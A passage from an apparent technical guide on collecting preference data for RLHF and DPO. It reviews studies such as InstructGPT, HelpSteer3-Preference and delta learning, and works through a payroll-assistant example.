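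Preference pairs made from news articles raised it further, to 79%. In each pair, the chosen response was a larger model's summary and the rejected response was the original human reference, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for model-written text. The resulting models also produced less varied summaries. By contrast, moving from engineering questions to cooking questions on Reddit, which changed the subject but kept the question-and-answer format, usually changed the results by only a few points, in either direction.

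A mismatch in language can be easier to spot than a mismatch in users, because annotators usually see only the prompt. At least 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. But InstructGPT's annotators had to guess what a customer wanted without seeing where the answer would be used. The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.

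### Sampling real requests

InstructGPT also provides the best historical evidence for starting from real requests. For comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples from each. Both are public collections that turn standard language-processing datasets into written instructions. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.

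InstructGPT had gone through RLHF and the other two models had not, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the prompts. Comparing them with the supervised model from the same project, which had learned by imitation from about 13,000 prompts, is fairer. That model still did slightly better than both. Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets also rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

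The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, which favored InstructGPT because it was trained on similar prompts. On several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, RLHF initially made the model worse than GPT-3. The evidence therefore supports matching the data to the intended use, but does little to show which dataset is better in general.

The team took most of its prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try the models and where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. It prepared the prompts in four steps:

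- It removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long passage.
- It kept at most 200 prompts per user, so that a few heavy users could not define the task.
- It put all of a user's prompts in either the training set or a test set, never both.
- It filtered personal details out of the training prompts.

A new product has no log of user prompts. For the first InstructGPT models, annotators wrote the prompts themselves. They wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. In *HelpSteer* (2023), the annotation vendor wrote about half the prompts and the rest came from templates.

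Random sampling from a prompt log mostly returns common, easy requests, so teams usually divide the log into groups and set a quota for each. HelpSteer2 (Wang et al.) divided the log by topic and had a language model rate each prompt's complexity on a five-point scale. The top level got twice the weight of each of the other four, so it makes up a third of the sample when the log has enough such prompts.

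HelpSteer2 took more than 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. ShareGPT had few of the summarising and extraction tasks that businesses need, so the team added a small number of its own prompts. Even so, the change of source made the dataset mostly conversational. The average prompt was 713 characters long, compared with 2,492 in the original HelpSteer, whose prompts often included a document to work on.

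Some important requests are rare in any log of user prompts. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. A team that wants its assistant to correct false premises has to deliberately collect prompts that contain them.

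### Writing the guidelines

OpenAI's instructions to annotators for InstructGPT are still the best-known public example. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluation, where annotators judged whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. The researchers defined each word by describing specific behaviour. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the wording was wrong, and does not ramble. A truthful summary adds nothing to its source. An email reply should not include an invented excuse for missing a meeting, but a letter to Socrates can include made-up context because the task implies it.

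When the three criteria conflict, the instructions usually put truth and harmlessness first. But annotators should choose the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. By this rule, annotators should still choose response A to the landlord prompt in the first section, despite its invented detail about hot water. For borderline cases, annotators asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

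Annotators had used a different ranking when labelling the training comparisons, putting helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed the order for the evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Putting these first in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse, which they left for later work. Because the training labels favoured helpfulness, the model followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

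The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. An instruction to reward admissions of uncertainty needs a limit, such as rewarding a caveat only if it could change what the user does.

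Vague criteria make annotators guess. Early in the project, annotators marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", which depended on how someone would use it. The team replaced this with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group. In the first HelpSteer project, annotators received a definition of every level on every rating scale, along with worked examples.

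Guidelines affect what annotators pay attention to, or at least what they report. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to focus on substance. When they analysed the written reasons for each preference, only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views or manner. But people may not notice everything that sways them, so style could still have influenced the labels.

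Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences of researchers at OpenAI influenced the labels through the instructions they wrote and their answers to annotators' questions about difficult cases.

### Piloting and revising

The first draft of guidelines will miss cases. In HelpSteer2's initial collection, annotators' helpfulness ratings had a weighted Cohen's kappa of only 0.465. Wang and colleagues worked with their vendor to settle recurring questions, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear and whether coherence includes consistency with earlier turns. Kappa rose to 0.706, but not only because of better wording. The team also added reviews, removed unreliable annotators and kept the ratings that agreed most.

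Lambert describes the same process in commercial contracts. The buyer and vendor first agree on a detailed document of priorities and corner cases. Under a typical contract, the vendor then delivers data weekly for about six weeks, and the first weeks are mainly for calibration. Teams expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Labels made under an old wording of the guidelines follow a different standard, so every record should include the version the annotator used.

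### HelpSteer3-Preference

Earlier HelpSteer datasets left out programming and non-English tasks. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited separate groups of people for these tasks. Their dataset has 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

| Subset | Samples | Source of prompts | Requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | No particular expertise |
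| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 4,918 | WildChat | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language |

WildChat is a log of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. In *HelpSteer3*, the companion paper that describes the prompts, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain that they used WildChat for the first two subsets to avoid repeating prompts from HelpSteer2. They balanced the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, and the ShareGPT prompts by language. The code subset covers 14 programming languages, with Python at 38%, and the multilingual subset covers 13 natural languages, with Chinese at 30%.

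Two different models from a pool of seventeen answered each prompt. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-level scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and gave a short reason. They could also reject both responses. The team then combined the labels that agreed most.

All annotators used the same ranking of criteria. Overall helpfulness came first, followed by correctness and completeness, and then clarity. Length and complexity of language counted only as tie-breakers, and annotators who considered two responses equal were to lean slightly towards the shorter one. Annotators weighed mistakes by their consequences instead of counting them. For example, if a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets only the team wrong.

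Two groups had extra instructions. Multilingual annotators penalised responses in an unexpected language. Code annotators checked whether a program was correct, had enough comments and followed an established coding style. Their written reasons reflect this, with 38% mentioning length or detail, compared with 31% in the general subset.

### Results by subset

Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different subsets and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect errors, some as small as a single word, when the length and formatting of the responses vary. JudgeBench contains pairs of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions. The scores are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

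| Training data | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, overall | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 77.1 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| STEM | 78.4 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code | 73.5 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 66.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 66.7 |
| All four | 78.5 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 71.4 |

The reward model trained only on code scored 65.5% and 54.8% on the benchmarks' code sections, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained on the STEM subset scored higher on both, with little more than half as many samples. The researchers attribute this to a difference in standards. The annotators rewarded comments and style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks use only correctness to determine which of two programs is better, and many of the correct programs in RM-Bench have no comments.

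Other results support this explanation. On RM-Bench, the code-only model was right 94.0% of the time when the correct response was also longer or more heavily formatted, the best result of any model in the comparison, but only 52.2% of the time when the incorrect response was. In its training data, the preferred responses were on average 19.4% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 3.6% in the multilingual subset.

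The researchers did not collect a second set of code labels based on correctness alone, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The JudgeBench figure is also imprecise because the benchmark has only 42 coding problems, so the difference between 54.8% and 66.7% is five problems.

Matching the subject is not enough. This subset may be useful to a team that wants code its colleagues can maintain, but a team that wants programs to pass tests should label correctness or use the tests as a reward. Reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on the three English subsets raised the policy's score on real users' programming requests from 51.7 to 62.0, while the multilingual reward model raised it only to 54.7. A language model judged the answers, and the English data included much more than code, so the gain cannot be credited to the code labels alone.

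Training on all the data did not give the best results either. The reward model trained on all four subsets scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. Training on the multilingual subset alone gave 82.4% on RM-Bench, and training on the three English subsets gave 73.7% on JudgeBench. The two sources seem to have taught different preferences about length, which a single score has to average. When both responses were concise, the English and multilingual models each scored about 85%. When the incorrect response was longer, the English model fell to 60% and the multilingual model to 78%.

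Mixing did less damage to reward models that write a critique before giving a score. One such model scored 75.1% on JudgeBench when trained on all four subsets, 73.4% when trained on the English subsets, and 72.3% when trained on the multilingual subset. But each judgement took more than 100 times as much computation, which makes these models hard to use in reinforcement learning.

The English reward model produced the stronger policy overall, raising the ArenaHard score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the multilingual one. It also made answers on one benchmark almost four times as long. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a text format for music, the policy added an introduction to the notation, an explanation of each choice, a list of software and tips for composing. A folk musician would probably want only the tune, but Wang and colleagues think the additions would suit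 a beginner, and they suspect that many of the general annotators were beginners in such subjects.

### A worked example: payroll questions

Suppose a company sells payroll software in one country and wants an assistant for its customers, who are owners and office managers of firms with fewer than 50 employees. The budget covers 6,000 preference pairs, each with a different prompt. Public data will not help much. For instance, the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference skipped every request for legal or financial advice.

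The team starts with a full year of questions to the help desk, because some tasks come up only at the end of the tax year. It removes duplicates and personal details, limits the number of questions from any one firm, and sorts the rest into six types.

| Type of request | Share of questions | Pairs if proportional | Pairs collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating pay and deductions | 30% | 1,800 | 1,500 |
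| Deadlines and filings | 25% | 1,500 | 900 |
| Sick pay, holiday and parental leave | 15% | 900 | 1,200 |
| Starters and leavers | 12% | 720 | 800 |
| Messages to employees | 10% | 600 | 600 |
| Correcting past mistakes | 8% | 480 | 1,000 |

Corrections get twice their proportional share because they are difficult and a bad answer makes an existing problem worse. Deadlines get fewer pairs because a program can check most dates. Within each type, 40% of the prompts need one step, 40% need several, and 20% omit a necessary fact or contain a mistaken assumption. That last group comes to 1,200 pairs, and payroll specialists write some of its prompts if the log has too few.

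These quotas affect how the team should read its results. If the reward model ranks 60% of correction pairs and 80% of all other pairs correctly, its accuracy is 76.7% on the collected mix but 78.4% on the mix that customers send.

The guidelines fit on half a page:

Guidelines for comparing two answers to a payroll question could tell annotators to assume that the user runs or manages a small firm, has no payroll training, and will act on the answer today. Annotators compare the responses on accuracy, then completeness, then tone, moving to the next point only if the responses are level. For accuracy, they check amounts, dates and rules against a reference sheet. A mistake that changes someone's pay or makes the firm miss a deadline outweighs any number of small slips. If the question omits a fact that changes the answer, the response should ask for it or state its assumption, and an unstated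 guess counts as a mistake. A complete response lets the user finish the job, so annotators look for the result, the calculation, the next step and any deadline, and give no credit for general background. For tone, they prefer plain, calm language that does not blame the user. If the responses are level on all three points, they choose the shorter one. They give credit for "ask an accountant" only if the reference sheet lists the problem as one for an accountant, and otherwise treat it as a missing answer. They skip a pair if it contains an employee's real details or if they cannot check it with the reference sheet.

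In one example prompt, a manager asks what to pay an employee for June. The employee earns 2,600 a month and started on 11 June 2026. Response A explains that the answer depends on the contract. The pay is 1,733.33 if the firm counts calendar days (20 of 30) or 1,654.55 if it counts working days (14 of 22). Response B congratulates the manager on the new hire, gives 1,733.33 and sets out the calculation in a neat table. An annotator without guidelines could easily prefer B. Under these guidelines, A wins on accuracy because B assumed calendar days without saying so, and the annotator does not weigh B's friendlier tone.

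Before full collection, two annotators independently label a pilot of 120 pairs, 20 of each type, and disagree on 36. In 14 of the 36, one response refers the user to an accountant. The draft guidelines included an instruction to reward professional referrals "where appropriate", which the two annotators had interpreted differently. The team replaces that instruction with the rule on referrals above and runs a second pilot with 120 new pairs. The annotators disagree on 22. The team sets aside the labels from the first pilot and begins collecting the 6,000 pairs.

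## Producing the responses to be compared

The payroll team now has prompts and guidelines, but each preference pair also needs two responses. If both responses guess at a missing fact, no label on that pair can teach the model to ask for it instead. The team has to decide which models write the responses, how many candidates to generate for each prompt, and how much the two responses in a pair should differ in quality.

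### How the responses limit what labels can teach

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple version of this limit. A step of DPO training leaves a good response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the pairs. If it does appear, it becomes more likely only when it wins more often in the data than the current model predicts. The proof assumes that training can change the probability of one response without affecting the others. In a real language model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others, but nobody can be sure whether it raises or lowers them.

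Reward models have the same problem, and it gets worse as the policy changes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses opens by complimenting the user. In 10,000 pairs, only about 20 contain one response with a compliment and one without, and only these give direct evidence of whether annotators like compliments. If the reward model wrongly scores compliments highly, reinforcement learning might raise the share of responses that open with one to 30%. A new batch of 500 pairs from the updated policy would then contain about 210 such comparisons, while the original 10,000 pairs would still contain only about 20.

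### Collecting in rounds

Pairs go stale in this way whenever the policy changes, so developers usually keep collecting new ones. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is the best-documented early case. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons in 14 batches while training five successive RLHF versions. It sampled responses from its latest chat models so that the reward model stayed accurate on the kind of text it had to score. On held-out comparisons of responses from Meta's own models, its helpfulness reward model picked the better response 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 and 53.8% for a public reward model from Open Assistant. The gap can't be attributed to fresh responses alone, because Meta's model had also learned from the same annotators and guidelines that produced the test comparisons.

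As the chat model improved, annotators marked more and more pairs as nearly equal, so later rounds cost more per useful label. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six further rounds for the next generation, in which Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved.

Old pairs still have some value. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because a reward model only has to rank old responses, while DPO directly changes how likely the policy is to produce them. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) found that low-quality responses harmed DPO more than reinforcement learning with a reward model. The paper's remedy can also serve as a test for stale pairs. Before each pass through the data, the current policy answers every prompt, and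 the method drops a pair if a reward model scores the policy's answer higher than the chosen response. This improved results on a dataset of mixed quality, although most of the experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters.

The payroll team could do the same by splitting its 6,000 pairs into three rounds of 2,000 and retraining the assistant after each. The first round would focus on the starting model's mistakes, and the last on those that remain after retraining.

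### How strong is the case for on-policy data?

Lambert admits in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. That need doesn't apply to instruction data, which a base model simply imitates.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, compares DPO on a model's own responses with DPO on another model's. EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own responses. When it trained on responses from aya-3B instead, its results improved by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers attribute the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, since aya-3B's responses had worked well for training aya-3B itself. But aya-3B is the smaller model, and responses good enough to improve it may have been less useful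 for training EuroLLM.

Reward models also seem to work better when they are related to the policy. For *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning 17 times, each time with a different reward model. The starting policy was always Tülu 3 8B SFT, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling, picking one of 16 responses. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

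| Reward model built on | Training prompts similar to the policy's | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Yes | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 | No | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Yes | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The policy started at 54.1, so the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved it. The same reward models were the best at choosing among 16 responses from the unchanged policy, which shows that they could judge its initial outputs well. They judged less well once training moved the policy away from those outputs. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so sharing a base model was not enough to prevent this. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model,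 but they did not establish whether this explains the result.

The second row of the table suggests that prompts, like responses, can fall too far outside the reward model's training data. When Wang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade, prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. They reused prompts from the reward model's own training pairs instead.

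This evidence favours using responses from the policy or a closely related model, particularly for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that every response must come from one of them. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, replacing 10% of a good dataset with pairs containing on-policy rejected responses raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by a language model, from 34.5 to 39.4. Replacing 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were weaker, replacing 10% raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

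### One model or several, and how many candidates

Sampling twice from the policy is the simplest way to make a pair, and it exposes the policy's actual mistakes. However, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that such data are limited by what the policy can already produce. If the payroll assistant almost never asks for a contract, two samples will almost never include a response that does. For Llama 3, Meta addressed this by sampling from several of its own models, which were trained on different data mixtures and had different strengths. Annotators could also edit the chosen response, which can supply a good response that no model produced. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen, rejected.

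If the responses come from several models and one of them wins nearly every comparison, a reward model can predict the labels from the winning model's style rather than from the content.

Generating more candidates tends to improve the chosen response, but each additional candidate helps less. The table gives the expected results in standard deviations, assuming that the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed and that the team can identify the best one.

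| Candidates | Best response above the average | Best above a random other response | Best above the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.37 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.63 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 | 3.53 |

If the quality of responses is normally distributed, going from two candidates to four raises the expected quality of the best one by 0.47 standard deviations. Going from eight to 16 raises it by 0.34 and takes eight more responses instead of two. A person or model also has to judge all the responses, and an unreliable judge will reduce the gain.

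The candidates also need to differ. RLHF tends to make a model's responses more alike, and one remedy is to raise the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. *Llama 2* reports that a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for finding high-scoring responses among 10 to 100 samples from its RLHF-trained model.

### How large a gap

Pairs of responses that are close in quality are hard to label and hard to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of the near-ties. A model also has little to learn from very easy pairs if it already ranks them correctly.

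A wide gap can come from a better chosen response or a worse rejected one. Pan and colleagues showed mathematically how DPO uses the two sides. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

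where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty in the DPO loss and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. A response gains probability where it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The result doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model being true.

Take payroll questions that omit a necessary fact, with three kinds of response.

| Response | Reference model | Among chosen | Among rejected | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
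|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the fact | 70% | 40% | 80% | 24% | 3% |
| Asks for the fact | 20% | 50% | 10% | 69% | 95% |
| Refers to an accountant | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 2% |

Asking is five times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, so at $\beta = 1$ its weight is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, compared with $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$ for guessing. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ratios are squared. In practice $\beta$ is often between 0.03 and 0.1, where the formula would put almost all the weight on asking. Training normally stops well before that point.

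Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in kinds of response that are rare among the chosen responses, the trained policies will be similar. They tested this by training Tülu 3 8B SFT on about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from worst to best. The team then held either the chosen or the rejected response fixed and varied the other. The figures are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores, and the model scored 12.7 before this training.

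| Varied side | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected response (best one chosen) | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | – |
| Chosen response (worst one rejected) | – | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

Improving the chosen response added nearly 11 points to the score, while changing the rejected response changed the score by about three points. In a further experiment, better chosen responses raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed roughly the same. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

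They also analysed a setting in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. For small $\beta$, DPO in this setting is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their experiment was consistent with this, with scores of 37.6 for DPO and 35.8 for fine-tuning. A team that already has excellent written answers may therefore gain little by pairing them with its model's own attempts.

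### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this by proposing that the difference between two responses can improve a model even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. The starting model used 5.9 per response, and fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when DPO trained it to prefer three headings over two, it produced 81, far more than any response in the data, and turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired responses.

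They then tested the idea on general ability, again starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT. They took the prompts from Tülu 3's preference dataset and generated every chosen response with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected response with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. No one judged the pairs. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Model or training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, before preference training | 57.2 |
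| Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Trained on Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Trained on Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Trained on Tülu 3's own preference data | 63.0 |

Tülu 3's data came from much larger models, and having GPT-4o judge the responses cost about $10,000. When GPT-4o judged the new pairs, 80.5% of its judgements agreed with the rule that the larger model wins.

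The weak model is stronger in some areas than its average score suggests. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 on a mathematics test where Tülu 3 8B SFT scored 31.2, so imitating it could improve performance there. But the trained model also rose from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions. That gain is harder to explain as imitation because Qwen 3B scored only 64.0.

Geng and colleagues proved that the effect is possible in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. A student model and two teachers each point in some direction, and $\alpha$ measures how well that direction matches the correct one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels helps if

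$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle$$

where $c$, $r$ and $0$ stand for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and each $e$ is the part of a model's direction that is wrong. With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.8, the left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. The right side measures how far the teachers' difference in errors matches the student's own, and with many parameters it is usually close to zero. The condition can fail if the better teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does. The left side also shrinks as the student improves, to about 0.02 at 0.95.

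### How far the two findings conflict

Both teams used DPO on the same starting model, and much of their evidence is compatible. Geng and colleagues tested 21 pairings of Qwen models and found that results improved as the average quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' experiments may all have been larger than that, which would explain why widening them did so little. The two teams used different scales, so this can't be checked directly. Even Pan and colleagues' pairs of "low" over "worst" responses doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score.

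Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones it was trained on. Geng and colleagues' results contradict that, and so does Pan and colleagues' own formula for small $\beta$. In the payroll example, training on chosen responses that ask for the missing fact half the time produces a policy that asks for it 95% of the time. Geng and colleagues also found that once the chosen responses matched the starting model's level, improving them further brought little gain. Pan and colleagues saw continued gains as the chosen responses improved, but mostly on AlpacaEval 2, where moving from "low" to "best" chosen responses added 10.7 points, compared with about one point each in mathematics and instruction following. A team that cares most about chat quality therefore has more reason to pay for excellent chosen responses.

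Training on pairs of strong responses can make the student worse, even when the gap in quality between them is large. This happened when Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, and the researchers suspect that this suppressed good behaviour because even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own.

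The delta learning results also weaken the case for on-policy data in DPO, since none of the responses came from Tülu 3. They also conflict with Morimura and colleagues' filter, which would discard many pairs whose chosen response is no better than the policy's. A sensible default is to use chosen responses at least as good as the policy's typical output, ensure that annotators can see the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and put no effort into making the rejected response worse.

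### Choosing which pairs to label

If labels are the main expense, a team can generate many responses and pay to label only the most useful pair for each prompt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system that does this in five steps, one batch of prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families each answer every prompt.
2. A set of small reward models, sharing one frozen language model, scores the responses. The average is the estimated quality $r$, and the spread $s$ measures uncertainty.
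3. A selection rule picks two responses for each prompt.
4. A judge labels the pair.
5. The reward models train on all the labels so far, which improves the estimates for the next batch.

The selection rule makes most of the difference. Suppose that four responses have these estimates, with a range of one spread either side.

| Response | Estimate | Spread | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
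| B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 to 1.9 |

InfoMax, which selects the most uncertain comparison, picks B and D. Double Thompson sampling, which is designed to find the best response, usually picks A and B. The two new rules are DeltaUCB and DRTS. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. It picks A and D, with a gap of $2.3 - (-0.1) = 2.4$. DRTS draws a plausible score for each response at random and pairs a high draw with a low one.

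Melikidze and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on about 60,000 pairs from each rule, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table gives gains over the untrained model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
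| Large Qwen over small Qwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Looking for the best response gave poor results because it often paired two strong responses that differed little. The fixed Qwen pairing, based on delta learning, was the best for DPO and by far the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward models to the pairing's lack of variety. The result is also consistent with the risk that a reward model learns to recognise which model wrote a response. The fixed pairing also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

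With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. The rules don't save computation, because 10,000 prompts require 300,000 responses, even though the judge compares only 20,000 of them. The judge was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels a team would save with human annotators, whose labels may be noisier.

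### Bad answers from the better model

Wang and colleagues designed some of Nemotron-Cascade's pairs so that the reward model could not succeed by identifying which response came from the stronger model. The weaker model, DeepSeek-V3, answers the original prompt, and its answer becomes the chosen response. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrites the prompt so that it is slightly off topic. The stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answers the rewritten prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt.

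For the payroll prompt about an employee who started on 11 June, the rewritten prompt might ask about one who left on 11 June. The stronger model would answer the rewritten prompt clearly and correctly, with a neat calculation, but the answer would be useless to the manager who asked the original question. A reward model that relies on polish would rank the pair the wrong way round. If the stronger model had answered the original prompt well and the weaker one had answered it badly, the pair would have been too easy to rank.

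The researchers first checked the quality of the rewritten prompts by hand and with a language model. They also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this did not work. Their method therefore covers only answers that miss the question. A payroll team would still need another source of pairs for answers that address the right question but give the wrong amount.

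## Choosing the form of the judgement

The payroll team now has two responses to each prompt and has to decide what annotators do with them. Annotators could choose the better response, score each one out of five, correct it, or check it against a list. The table applies each form of judgement to the question about the employee who started on 11 June. Response A gives the pay for both ways of counting days, and response B assumes calendar days without saying so.

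| Form | Sample item | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Which response is better? | A |
| Graded choice | Which is better, and is it slightly better, better or much better? | A is much better |
| Ranking | Put these four responses in order. | A, D, B, C |
| Separate rating | How good is response B, from 1 to 5? | 2 |
| Critique or edit | What is wrong with B? Correct it. | "Assumes calendar days", and a corrected reply |
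| Rubric | Does B explain that the amount depends on the contract? Does it give 1,733.33 for calendar days? | No; yes |

### Choices and their strength

A binary choice records which response won, but not by how much. It can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses, where every label counts the same. For this reason, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that comparisons favour policies with high median performance over those with a high average. For example, a payroll assistant would win 90% of comparisons if it were slightly friendlier than another on nine questions out of ten, even if it got an employee's pay wrong on the tenth.

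A graded choice also records how strong the preference is. Grading should take little extra time, since the annotator has already read both responses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used the same six-level scale and option to reject both responses as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They left out ties so that annotators would look for small differences.

A reward model can use the strength $m$ (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better) in two ways. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, the losses are

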